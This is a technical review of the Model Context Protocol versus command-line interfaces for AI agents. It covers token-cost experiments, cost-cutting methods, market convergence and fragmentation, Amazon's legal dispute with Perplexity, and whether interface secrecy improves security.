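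4. Save the edit to the branch as a commit.
5. Submit a pull request, which proposes merging the branch.
6. Count the files in a certain folder and report the number.

The experiment used seven host programs and five models, though not in every combination. The five host programs that support MCP did the task once with GitHub's MCP server, which offers 44 tools, and once with only a command line. The other two, pi and Tau, are deliberately minimal and don't support MCP.

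After each run, a script checked the repository for the branch, the patched file and the pull request, and compared the reported file count with the correct one. The cost figures include only runs that passed all four checks. For the MCP runs, the researchers also removed the shell's GitHub credentials, because agents often use tools other than the ones being tested. In an earlier experiment, only 6 of 21 agents used the MCP tools exclusively, and another 6 finished the task without using them at all.

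The table gives the median input tokens of completed runs.

| Host program | Command line only | With MCP | Completed runs (command line, MCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | not supported | 4, none |
| Tau | 16,459 | not supported | 4, none |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 | 4, 2 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 | 3, 4 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 | 3, 4 |
| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 | 4, 3 |
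| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 | 2, 3 |

In four of the five host programs that support both MCP and the command line, the median was lower with MCP. These medians can come from different mixes of models, so it is fairer to compare runs with the same host program and model. Thirteen combinations of host program and model completed the task both ways. In these, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line. The median ratio was 0.93, and nine of the thirteen ratios fell between 0.61 and 1.30.

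Most of those differences could be due to chance. Alier Forment and colleagues ran every configuration that used a local model three times. The run that used the most tokens typically used 1.5 times as many as the run that used the fewest, and in one case 5.4 times as many. They conclude that the experiment cannot detect a difference smaller than about twofold, and they call the comparison of the two interfaces inconclusive. The results do count against the idea that MCP always uses 10 or 30 times as many tokens as the other interface.

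The ratio of 29 comes from a single pairing of Codex with a 27-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. With MCP in Codex, the model used 2.4 million tokens and 108 tool calls to finish the task. In Tau, the same model needed 17,416 tokens. Someone who had tested only that model in Codex could have honestly reported 29 as the ratio for MCP in general.

Host programs made a larger and steadier difference. Across all completed runs, median token use ranged from 14,660 in pi to 288,808 in qwen-code, a factor of about 20. The gap was 28-fold in the command-line runs alone, where MCP wasn't present, although Claude Code's figure there depends on only two runs. The experiment can't show which features cause the gap, because pi and Tau leave out much more than MCP.

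Cost also rose less than token use. Across the five host programs that support both MCP and the command line, the median MCP run used 57% more tokens than the median command-line run, but cost 12% more at list prices and 20% more with a 90% discount for cached input. These cost differences mean little, because the models' list prices differ by a factor of 20 and the mix of models was not the same for MCP and command-line runs.

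MCP and the command line each failed in 3 of 19 runs, and each completed 25 of 29 repeat runs. But the failed MCP runs happened to be expensive, taking 12.9% of the money spent on MCP, while failed command-line runs took 2.2% of command-line spending. Six failures are too few to say whether the interface contributed to this difference. MCP's share had been above 40% before the researchers fixed a mistyped credential in their own setup.

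The task favours the command line in that GitHub has a mature command-line program, `gh`, that models can use well, while many services have nothing comparable. Most configurations with commercially hosted models also ran only once.

### Other comparisons

A newer experiment, reported in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026), removes more of the differences between the two interfaces. Shi, Pang and Li generated an MCP version and a command-line version of the same set of actions and sent both through the same software. They tested six models in three simulated environments: a household, an online shop and a science laboratory. Across the 18 combinations, MCP used between 0.58 and 1.23 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.98.

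This agrees well with the thirteen pairs, but the comparison is narrower. Both versions had to list the available actions, which removed the command line's main supposed advantage, that the model needs no list. The result therefore shows that MCP's format costs about the same as a command format, but not how much an agent saves by relying on commands it already knows. The format also affected success for some models. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7% on the household tasks with commands and 20.1% with MCP, but did slightly better with MCP on the shop tasks.

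Two software companies have compared MCP with the command line using Playwright, a browser-control tool that supports both. In Ranger's *The Hidden Cost of Fewer Tokens*, an agent using the MCP version finished a ten-step website check with about 50,000 tokens in its input, compared with 22,000 to 24,000 for the command-line version. However, the MCP version was about twice as fast, and a typical run cost $0.39, compared with $0.54 for the command-line version.

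The command-line version needed about 40 calls where MCP needed 14, because it saved each page snapshot to a file that the agent then had to search. Each MCP call returned the full snapshot directly, so the agent always had the current page in its input. Every extra call added a turn, in which the agent wrote more text and the whole input was sent again. The length of the final input, which practitioners often quote, is therefore a poor guide to the bill.

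By July 2026 the gap in length had nearly closed too. Checkly's *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?*, whose author had given up MCP servers five months earlier to save tokens, reports one shopping task run three times each way. The MCP sessions ended at 48,000 to 50,000 tokens and the command-line sessions at 45,000 to 48,000. Playwright's MCP server had begun to save its snapshots to files as well, and Claude Code had stopped loading every tool description at the start. One task on one tool is weak evidence, and these figures measure only the final input. But both changes are real, and they explain why older comparisons now mislead.

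### How host programs cut the cost without leaving MCP

The simplest way to reduce token use is to fetch tool descriptions on demand. The host program gives the model one search tool, and only the descriptions that match the model's searches enter its input. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cuts the input before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests also rose, from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, because the model had fewer similar tools to confuse. Anthropic expects little benefit for agents that have fewer than ten tools or use all their tools in every session.

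Alier Forment and colleagues offer some independent evidence from five host programs. One of them, Hermes, sent the model 7 tool descriptions with each request and fetched the rest of GitHub's when the model called for them. The other four sent all 44 every time. The median completed run used 70,836 tokens in Hermes and 216,986 in the others, about three times as many.

That comparison sets 4 runs of one program against 12 runs of four others, and the researchers don't claim that delivery explains the gap. In their tests with no MCP server attached, Hermes used 83,954 tokens, already far fewer than three of the other four programs, so most of its advantage probably has some other cause.

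In the experiment, Claude Code sent all 44 descriptions, whereas Checkly found that it loaded them on demand. The difference may be due to configuration, since most of the experiment's Claude Code runs went through a proxy to other companies' models.

Agents can load tool descriptions on demand without depending on one vendor. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that starts with no descriptions of outside tools and looks them up by keyword, which cut their initial overhead to under 5%. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a server that offers the search as an ordinary MCP tool. Six existing products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, could use it without modification. However, an agent may never find a tool whose maker described it badly.

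*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, a review published in October 2026, concludes that this technique removes MCP's main cost disadvantage. It relies on practitioners' reports of 85- to 160-fold reductions. Those figures cover only the descriptions, so they are weak evidence of the total cost of a task.

A second method, code execution, also reduces how much of the tools' results the model reads. The model writes a short program that calls several tools, instead of requesting them one at a time, and only the program's final output enters the model's input. For instance, an agent finding out which of 20 employees overspent on travel would read two or three names instead of more than 2,000 expense items.

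The best-known figure for this method comes from Anthropic, which describes a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%, when an agent copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into the sales system Salesforce and reads only the two tool descriptions it needs. This shows what is possible when an agent has a very large number of tools and needs almost none of them, but Anthropic reports no controlled test for the figure. When Anthropic measured code execution on complex research tasks, average use fell from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37%.

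Independent tests also find savings, mostly on tasks with a lot of work to combine. In *E-Bench* (2026), code sharply reduced the number of MCP calls on tasks that need many tools, but made almost no difference on tasks where the models chose not to write any. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) cites a comparison in which code matched or beat ordinary tool calls for 11 of 14 models. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) tested the method on ten MCP servers with two tasks each. According to the summary in *Beyond Plain MCP*, it found that the method saved tokens and time but increased the attack surface.

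The largest experiment, *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026), compares code with a plain command line, not with MCP. It covers 11,700 attempts to fix bugs using six tool designs. Agents that wrote Python used 56.3% fewer tokens than agents with only a shell and solved a similar share of the problems. However, the weakest model was less dependable with Python. It solved 0.2% of problems in all nine attempts with Python, 2.0% with the shell, and 9.4% when it also had a small set of clearly defined tools. Defined tools, which MCP provides, may therefore be worth some extra tokens to people who run small models.

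Code execution also has drawbacks. Someone has to maintain a secure environment to run programs that a model has just written, and reviewers may see less of what happened inside it.

The July 2026 version of MCP added two measures related to caching. One concerns traffic between the host program and the server. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to attach two hints to a list of tools. `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the list stays fresh, and `cacheScope` states whether different users may share a stored copy. The host program can then avoid requesting the list again. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that the host may also ignore the hints, and that the default freshness in the Python library is zero. The hints don't change what the model reads, so they save network traffic but not tokens.

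The other measure, listing a server's tools in a fixed order, does affect the bill, and the Model Context Protocol specification now recommends it. A provider's cache typically recognises repeated text only up to the first difference. If a server returned the same tools in a new order, the provider would charge full price for everything after the first tool that had moved. In the worked example, a list that changed order at every turn could raise the bill from 29,000 tokens back towards 200,000.

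### Agents that write their own formats

A more radical way to save money is to let agents invent an interface whenever they need one. Marro, La Malfa and colleagues built such a system for messages between agents, called Agora, shortly before MCP came out (*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, 2024).

1. Two agents begin in ordinary language, and each message needs a model to write or read it.
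2. If they expect to repeat the exchange, they negotiate a format and write it down in a plain-text protocol document. A hash, a short code computed from the text, identifies the document.
3. Each agent's model writes a small program that handles messages in this format.
4. From then on, each message names the hash, and the programs deal with it without calling a model.
5. If a program fails or a request is unusual, the agents return to ordinary language.

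In the first demonstration, a tour-booking agent asked a weather agent for forecasts. They agreed on a format in which the request gives a location and a date, and the reply gives the temperature, the rainfall and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating the format and writing programs to handle it cost $0.043, while an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020, so the format paid for itself by the third use. The second demonstration, with 100 agents and 1,000 queries, cost $7.67 using Agora and $36.23 using only ordinary language.

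The fivefold saving came from replacing models with ordinary programs. An MCP server is usually an ordinary program already, so the experiment doesn't show that custom formats are cheaper than a shared one. But models in 2024 could design working interfaces for a few cents, which supports the idea that AI will make new interfaces and converters cheap.

Agora would also produce an unusual kind of fragmentation, with a great many formats but few of them secret. Any agent can download a protocol document and check it against its hash. In the larger demonstration, agents shared these documents through three databases and came to agree on the same protocols for the same tasks.

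*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, still includes Agora and describes the same reasoning about cost. A more recent system, presented in Parmar's *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026), applies that reasoning while keeping the shared protocol. A model explores the available MCP tools once and saves a plan, which software then replays over MCP without the model. For a job that copies the state of a large computer cluster into a database, Parmar puts the planning at about 54,000 tokens and each later run at 150. An agent that handled every call itself would use about 1.25 million tokens per run.

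The last figure is an estimate that assumes a flat allowance per step and an agent that makes about 2,000 calls one by one. A capable agent would probably write a loop, so the true saving is likely to be smaller. But for any job that repeats exactly, a saved plan removes most of the running cost, and the tools stay on MCP.

### Whether cost is a reason to leave

Katz and Shapiro's warning about common standards applies when the cost per use is large compared with the network effect, which it usually isn't for current agents. In *MKA*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used an average of 2.43 million tokens over 29 turns. Descriptions totalling 10,000 tokens, resent every turn, would make up about 12% of that, and a smaller share of the bill after caching. Astra used the fewest tokens of the models tested but cost more per task than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ($6.03 against $5.63), which used nearly three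 times as many at lower prices. A firm would often cut its bill more by changing its model or host program than by changing its protocol.

The main exception is an agent with a fixed job. If it always needs the same four operations, a general catalogue describes many others it will never use, and direct calls to a service's web API are simple to write. Another exception is a small model that runs on a company's own computers, because it has less room for descriptions and the company may not get a caching discount. A firm that charges its customers a flat fee also has more reason to care about token costs than one that passes the bill on. Some firms, such as Perplexity, have moved away from MCP, but the experiments give a firm that needs many changing services little reason to do the same on cost alone.

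Cost pressure mainly changes how host programs use MCP, which can cause a less visible kind of fragmentation. Anthropic's tool search and code execution are features of its own platform, with their own settings. A company that builds around them keeps its MCP servers but becomes more dependent on Anthropic's format for traffic between the host program and the model. Offering search as an MCP tool avoids most of that dependence, so fragmentation depends more on which method companies choose than on how much it saves.

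The price of a given level of capability is also falling fast, while use is growing. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's libraries had quadrupled during the year, which suggests that cost is not driving developers away. Total spending may still keep rising, because cheaper models encourage people to give agents longer tasks. But the descriptions matter less in longer tasks. In the worked example, their share of the input tokens falls from 51% over 20 turns to 9% over 200, unless the host program trims the history. The rest is calls and results, which would accumulate with any interface.

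## Where agent interfaces have converged and where they have split

If the economic reasoning holds, AI vendors should share a protocol for outside tools, because tools make their models more useful, but use separate interfaces where they compete. The market since late 2024 is a rough test of this, because there is no other market to compare it with and many of the people who have described it sell products for one side or the other.

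### Rivals adopted MCP before a foundation owned it

In March 2025, four months after Anthropic published MCP, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "people love MCP" and promised support across OpenAI's products. OpenAI added MCP to its toolkit for building agents that month and to ChatGPT's developer mode in September. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (Dubach, 2026) compares OpenAI's adoption of MCP to Apple's 1998 iMac, which had only USB ports and so pushed the makers of printers and keyboards to adopt USB. Google and Microsoft also adopted MCP. According to TinyFish, Google runs MCP servers for services such as Maps, and Microsoft has built MCP into Windows 11.

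In Katz and Shapiro's model, a dominant firm resists compatibility because it would lose the advantage of its large network. OpenAI had the most popular chatbot when it adopted MCP, but it had no large network of tools to protect because it had closed ChatGPT Plugins a year earlier. MCP gave its customers tools that other companies had already built. The decision therefore fits the view that vendors share whatever complements their models, but it is poor evidence of what a firm with its own large tool network would do.

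On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open source projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project, and the payments company Block contributed its agent, Goose. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, from Asimov's Addendum, reports that the founding "Platinum" members, among them Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, each paid $350,000. By March 2026 the foundation had 146 members, including JPMorgan Chase and Huawei.

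Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, write that the foundation exists to stop the agent ecosystem from splitting into incompatible vendor silos. They think the number of members matters less than a lasting process for new versions, conformance and changes. MCP's transfer to the foundation may help explain why rivals kept building on it, but not why they first adopted it, since OpenAI had committed to it almost nine months earlier.

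### What the growth figures measure

Monthly downloads of MCP's libraries rose from 97 million in December 2025 to more than 400 million by July 2026. The rise is good evidence that much more software includes MCP, but download counts don't measure how many agents use the protocol or how often. Automated systems that rebuild a program several times a day may download a library each time, and the library can also arrive as part of a larger package that never uses it. A server that handles a million calls a day, however, may account for only one download.

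Counts of servers vary even more, because each list has its own rules for what to include:

| What the count covers | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the official MCP Registry | November 2025 | Nearly 2,000 |
| Active public servers, by Anthropic's count | December 2025 | Over 10,000 |
| Entries in mcp.so, an unofficial list | March 2026 | Over 18,000 |
| Servers in the directory for Claude users | July 2026 | Over 950 |

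The last figure is probably the best guide to ordinary use, since Anthropic says millions of people use those servers every day. If so, a small fraction of all MCP servers may handle much of the traffic. None of these lists includes servers that companies build for their own staff.

### IBM's protocol merged into Google's

Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents give work to one another. An agent publishes an "Agent Card", a file at a known web address that describes what it can do and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task, which moves through stages such as "submitted", "working" and "input required" until it is complete. Neither agent has access to the other's tools or memory.

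MCP and A2A do different jobs, so having both isn't fragmentation. Google's documentation illustrates the difference with a car repair shop, where the mechanic uses MCP to work with the diagnostic equipment and the customer uses A2A to talk to the manager.

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol competed with A2A. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its protocol into A2A that August. IBM's engineers joined the committee that steers A2A's technical development.

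The fieldbus committees argued for well over a decade and then put incompatible systems into one standard, but IBM and Google reached an agreement within five months of A2A's launch. This was probably in part because few customers had yet built anything that depended on either protocol. A2A also had more than 150 partner organisations by July, so IBM would have struggled to catch up, and after June, adopting A2A no longer meant accepting a standard that Google owned. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, the bonus for owning the winning technology had become small compared with the gain from agreeing.

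### Five ways for an agent to pay

Payments went the other way. TinyFish lists five protocols for agents that spend money, all of which it dates to the months around the end of 2025:

| Protocol | Backers |
|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Stripe and OpenAI |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google |

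TinyFish attributes the rush to the demands of handling real money. A payment system needs records that will stand up in a dispute, a way to reverse failed transactions, fraud detection that works at an agent's speed, reports for regulators, and limits on what the agent can spend. Stripe, for example, created a payment token that lets an agent start a purchase with the buyer's permission but without seeing the card details. The token covers one transaction and expires.

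These needs are a good explanation for why an ordinary MCP tool call isn't enough, but a single payment protocol would serve them just as well. Commercial control better explains why there are several. All the backers earn money from payments or shopping, or want to, and if shops adopt a firm's protocol, that firm will have a say in which agents count as trustworthy and who pays for fraud. Token costs hardly matter here, because a few thousand tokens cost almost nothing compared with the purchase.

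Counting five separate protocols overstates the split. Visa's protocol mainly helps a shop tell genuine shopping agents from other bots, while Stripe and OpenAI's covers the checkout, so a shop could use both. Google backs two of the five. Shops are also used to supporting several systems at once, as they do with payment cards.

### Perplexity's move away from MCP

In March 2026 Denis Yarats, chief technology officer of the AI search company Perplexity, told the Ask 2026 conference that the company was moving away from MCP internally and back to web APIs and command lines. A social media post about the talk spread quickly. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, agreed and said he had written a command-line replacement for MCP in 30 minutes.

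Reports of Yarats's reasons conflict. Moon (2026), in *Perplexity's CTO Declared They're Leaving MCP*, reports him as saying that tool descriptions take up 72% of the context window (the most text a model can read at once), or 143,000 of 200,000 tokens. *Perplexity Is Learning What I Learned Six Months Ago* (2026) attributes a figure of 40–50% to the same talk. Zhang (2026), in *MCP Is Being Abandoned*, also gives 143,000 tokens, but credits the number to someone else's test of three servers, for GitHub, Playwright and a code editor.

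Cerebras' *The Debate of MCP vs. CLI Centers on Speed* (2026) reports that Perplexity gave no official explanation afterwards. Zhang's version seems the most plausible because Zhang names the servers that produced the number. If Zhang is right, the most widely quoted figure about Perplexity's decision is unrelated to the company.

The move was also narrower than many headlines suggested. Descope, which sells login and identity software, points out that Perplexity kept its public MCP server. Hjarni (2026) explains to users of its note-taking service that customers on Perplexity's paid plans could still connect their own MCP servers in November 2026. The setup guide in Conductor's *Perplexity* also covers MCP connections. Zhang adds that Perplexity mainly gave up local MCP, in which the host program and the server run on the same machine.

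Perplexity uses MCP with outsiders and direct connections inside the company. A firm that controls both the agent and the tool doesn't need a common format to connect them, and if it has only a few agents, a protocol saves it little work. Descope attributes the move to the space that tool descriptions took up and the trouble of logging in to each service. These reasons explain it reasonably well, but Perplexity may also have had a commercial motive, because it was promoting its own Agent API at the time.

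The payments company Stripe made the opposite choice. It built one central MCP server, called Toolshed, with nearly 500 tools for its hundreds of internal agents. When an engineer adds a tool, every agent can use it, though each agent starts with only a small selection. Connecting that many agents and tools separately would take a lot of work.

*MCP Stories From The Field* (Adler, 2026) describes Toolshed and reports that every large company Adler had spoken to in the previous three months, "dozens and dozens of them", used MCP heavily. Adler works for Sourcegraph, which sells code search to large companies and offers it through MCP, so the companies he spoke to aren't a random sample. But his report suggests that Perplexity's decision was not typical of large firms.

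### Why some developers prefer skills and command lines

Skills have technical advantages apart from their cost. Zhang built an MCP server that let Claude Code search a programmer's code and past conversations. Only about three of every ten results were useful, and the others sometimes misled the agent. The server couldn't filter them well because it ran as a separate program, without access to the agent's model. Giving it a capable model of its own would have required another account and set of credentials. In a later project, Zhang instead used a skill that has the agent run the search itself and keep only the results it judges relevant.

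Zhang's conclusion that MCP can't do this is too strong, because MCP has had a feature called sampling, in which a server requests that the host program run the model for it. Xiong and colleagues consider sampling important because the host program keeps control. But sampling works only if the host program supports it, whereas any agent that can read a skill can follow it.

Command lines have a different advantage, according to Jeremy Daer, a developer quoted by Willison. A good command-line program already fetches long lists page by page, waits when a service limits requests, and recognises failed logins, whereas an agent using a web API directly has to handle these itself. In Daer's experience, cheap models could use the command line reliably, while only expensive ones could use the API directly. This is an argument for well-packaged tools, and a good MCP server can provide the same help.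 One of Adler's customers found that an agent used the project tracker Jira poorly through its command line and much better through MCP, where each tool came with a description.

The choice between a command line and MCP often depends on whom the agent works for. Descope explains that a command-line program usually runs with the credentials of the person who started it. That works for a programmer automating their own work, but it is a problem for a product that acts for thousands of customers, because each must grant permission separately and none should see another's data. Developers can build these protections around a command line, but MCP's rules for remote servers already include a standard way for each user to log in and approve limited access. The difference is real, though Descope has an interest in stressing it because it sells systems that manage this kind of access.

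This split therefore comes mostly from technical need and partly from cost. The alternatives have also begun to converge. Anthropic released Agent Skills as an open standard in December 2025, and Microsoft adopted the format in Visual Studio Code and GitHub within weeks, according to O'Reilly's *Agent Skills Work*. Companies such as Notion now publish skills that connect agents to their services, according to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*. Developers who prefer skills to MCP have mostly moved from one open format to another.

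### Differences that remain within MCP

A standard can be widely adopted and still fragment, as USB has. The USB-C plug is now almost universal, but Dubach notes that two cables with identical plugs may carry anything from 5 to 240 watts and differ greatly in speed. MCP's optional extensions could similarly lead to products that share the protocol but support different features.

Interfaces for interactive charts and forms first split and then converged. OpenAI released its Apps SDK, a kit for building apps that run inside ChatGPT. These apps used ordinary MCP servers but also relied on new features in the host program, which, according to Asimov's Addendum, OpenAI documented poorly and did not intend other platforms to implement. An app written for ChatGPT could therefore use MCP correctly and still not work properly on other platforms. Developers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open source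 project MCP-UI later proposed a common version, MCP Apps, which is now an official MCP extension that Claude also supports.

OpenAI first met the technical need for interactive apps in its own product because that was quicker than waiting for a standard. It also had a reason to share the result, since companies are more willing to build an app that runs in several chatbots, and each additional app makes ChatGPT more useful. A vendor whose proprietary feature draws customers from competitors would have less reason to share it.

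Tasks, the extension for long-running work, entered the MCP specification in November 2025 and moved to the extensions framework in July 2026. The move keeps the core simple for developers who don't need the feature, but a host program may leave Tasks out.

Fragmentation inside companies is often unplanned. *The enterprise MCP scaling paradox* (Salatino and Broudoux, 2026) describes MCP servers built by whoever was available, in different programming languages and with different login systems. It proposes a common internal platform that every team's servers would use.

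They also explain why companies often write their own servers even when a vendor supplies one. A vendor's server tends to expose everything, sometimes through a very general tool such as `execute_sql`, which runs any database query. With a narrow tool such as `get_revenue_for_month`, an agent is less likely to make a mistake, and it is easier to decide who should be allowed to use the tool. Technical need accounts for these tailored tools, while the inconsistent logins and records are mainly due to poor coordination.

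### Splits by permission

An agent can support every open format and still be denied access to a service. The clearest example is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which doesn't involve an agent protocol. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Since the assistant uses the same website as human customers, Amazon can't exclude it simply by not offering an MCP server.

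Amazon sued in November 2025 (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*).

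The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. Both laws require that the defendant "access" a computer. The judges held that when someone tells the assistant to do something on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), so Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

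The suit continues in the district court, where the appeals court sent it back (McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted what Perplexity had told the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

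The August ruling makes it harder to use hacking laws against agents that act for a customer, at least within the Ninth Circuit, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve these agents. A shop can still try to detect and block agents, and an agent that works from screenshots is easy to disrupt by changing the page.

The assistant is in effect a converter, because it turns a website made for people into a tool for agents. Amazon's response fits well with Farrell and Saloner's finding that an incumbent may want to make conversion costly. Amazon sells advertising to people who browse its store and has its own shopping assistant, so it loses out when another company's agent does the browsing. Commercial control is the best explanation for its response. Security is a reasonable concern, since an attacker could use prompt injection to misuse an assistant logged in to a customer's account, but the same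 risk would apply to an agent that Amazon had approved.

Other firms charge for access instead of refusing it. Perplexity doesn't let free users add their own MCP servers. Salatino and Broudoux report that software vendors are still working out how to price their MCP servers, and that some haven't released one. Such charges don't change the protocol, but they can give a large firm's agents access to many more tools than a small firm's.

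### Whether bundled products could capture MCP

Asimov's Addendum argues that large vendors could come to control MCP in practice without changing the specification or closing it. It compares this to Android, Google's mobile operating system, whose source code anyone may use. Phone makers that wanted Google's apps, including Maps and the Play Store, had to agree to install all of them and make some of Google's services the default. Many other apps also came to depend on Google's background software. A manufacturer could legally leave out Google's apps and background software, but it would have had to build replacements for much of what its customers expected. The European Commission ruled much of the arrangement illegal in 2018 and fined Google €4.34 billion.

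For agents, the argument runs as follows.

1. The host program used to run on the developer's own computer, so the developer could change models without rewriting much.
2. In March 2025 OpenAI released the Responses API, which runs the whole cycle of model and tool calls on OpenAI's servers. Google later launched a similar service, and Anthropic can now also run code and call MCP servers without using the developer's machine.
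3. The vendor's own tools, such as web search, run on or near the same servers. A call to an outside MCP server has to travel there and back, so it takes longer.
4. Developers therefore drift towards the vendor's tools, and their agents come to rely on its stored conversations and settings.
5. Changing models then means replacing the whole system, even though every part of it may support MCP.

The third step is probably the weakest. If each call to an outside server adds a tenth of a second, an agent that makes 20 calls takes two seconds longer on a task that may last several minutes. This delay matters for a voice assistant, but seldom for an agent that writes code or prepares a report. Vendors could also remove it by letting developers run their own MCP servers beside the hosted agent, as Asimov's Addendum recommends.

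The dependence described in the last two steps is harder to dismiss. Moving stored conversations, permissions and settings to another vendor takes work even if the tools are portable. Anthropic's recent additions to Claude include a dashboard that shows the makers of MCP servers how their tools perform, and "tunnels" that connect Claude to servers on a private network. Both make MCP more useful, but they are features of Anthropic's products, so a company that relies on them would have to replace them if it switched vendors.

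The best evidence against capture is MCP Apps, since OpenAI helped turn a feature of its own product into a shared extension. Asimov's Addendum acknowledges that vendors have so far had a good record of sharing such innovations. It also quotes Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, who argues that one company's version of an open technology can become dominant on merit. He cites Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers.

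Android also differs from MCP in that Google had apps that phone makers could not easily replace. Agent tools such as web search and file search are available from many companies, and a developer who dislikes a vendor's hosted agent can still run a host program on their own machine. Capture would become more likely if a vendor owned a tool that most agents needed and offered it only inside its own product.

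## What theory and comparative studies say about secrecy as a defence

A vendor that keeps an interface private for commercial reasons may also believe that secrecy makes it safer. Armies had to decide whether secrecy improved the security of ciphers long before software companies faced the same question about source code.

### Secret keys and secret designs

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (English version from Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*), so only the key has to stay secret.

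In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the physical part of a system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. The French army relied on a code dictionary, which an enemy might capture in any battle where someone carried a copy. In effect, this limited coded messages to commanders-in-chief. Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be short enough to memorise and easy to change, although he doubted that armies could count on changing them during a long campaign.

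Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same idea to computers in a 1975 paper, part of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in the lecture slides *Principles*. Their rule of open design is "The design should not be secret". Protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of the design. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and sceptical users can check it too. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

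They added in a footnote that some people, especially in military security, would still hide a design that didn't depend on secrecy, because hiding it means an attacker needs more resources and runs a greater risk of detection. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. As Petitcolas notes, designers have to assume that the enemy knows the method, but they don't have to publish it.

In an agent interface, an access credential is a key and the message format is part of the design. An issuer can cancel and replace a leaked credential, but a vendor whose secret format leaks can restore the secrecy only by changing every program that uses the format.

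Prompt injection doesn't fit this scheme well, because the attacker needs no key. A vendor can hide the rules of a filter that looks for planted instructions, but those rules are part of the filter's design, and an attacker can learn about them by trying different wordings.

### Why openness might help both sides equally

Hiding a design makes flaws harder to find, both for attackers and for the people trying to remove them. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2002 that under simple assumptions these two effects cancel exactly (*Security in Open versus Closed Systems*). He restated the argument in 2005 (*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*).

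1. A program has many bugs, some much easier to find than others. If testers find bug i at an average rate of Eᵢ per hour, the chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt).
2. Testers find the easy bugs first. After a million hours, they have found most of the bugs that take less than a million hours to find.
3. Adding up the remaining bugs, each weighted by its own rate, gives a total failure rate of about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing therefore halves the failure rate.
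4. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and attackers don't, the rate at which attackers find flaws falls to K/(λt).
5. But if the testers also worked without the code, their t hours achieved only as much as t/λ hours with it. They left more bugs behind, and the rate for someone who has the code is λK/t. Attackers without it are λ times slower, which brings the rate back to K/t.

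The K/t formula follows from how the bugs are distributed. Anderson's appendix shows that after long testing, the time needed to find each of the bugs that matter is spread evenly across orders of magnitude. About as many take 1,000 to 10,000 hours to find as take 10,000 to 100,000. Software improves slowly because each tenfold increase in testing removes roughly one such group.

Suppose K is 10, testers have spent 10,000 hours on a program, and λ is 5, the top of the range Anderson cites for mature systems. The table shows how long an attacker needs, on average, to find a flaw.

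| | Attackers have the source code | Attackers don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had the source code | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Testers didn't have it | 200 hours | 1,000 hours |

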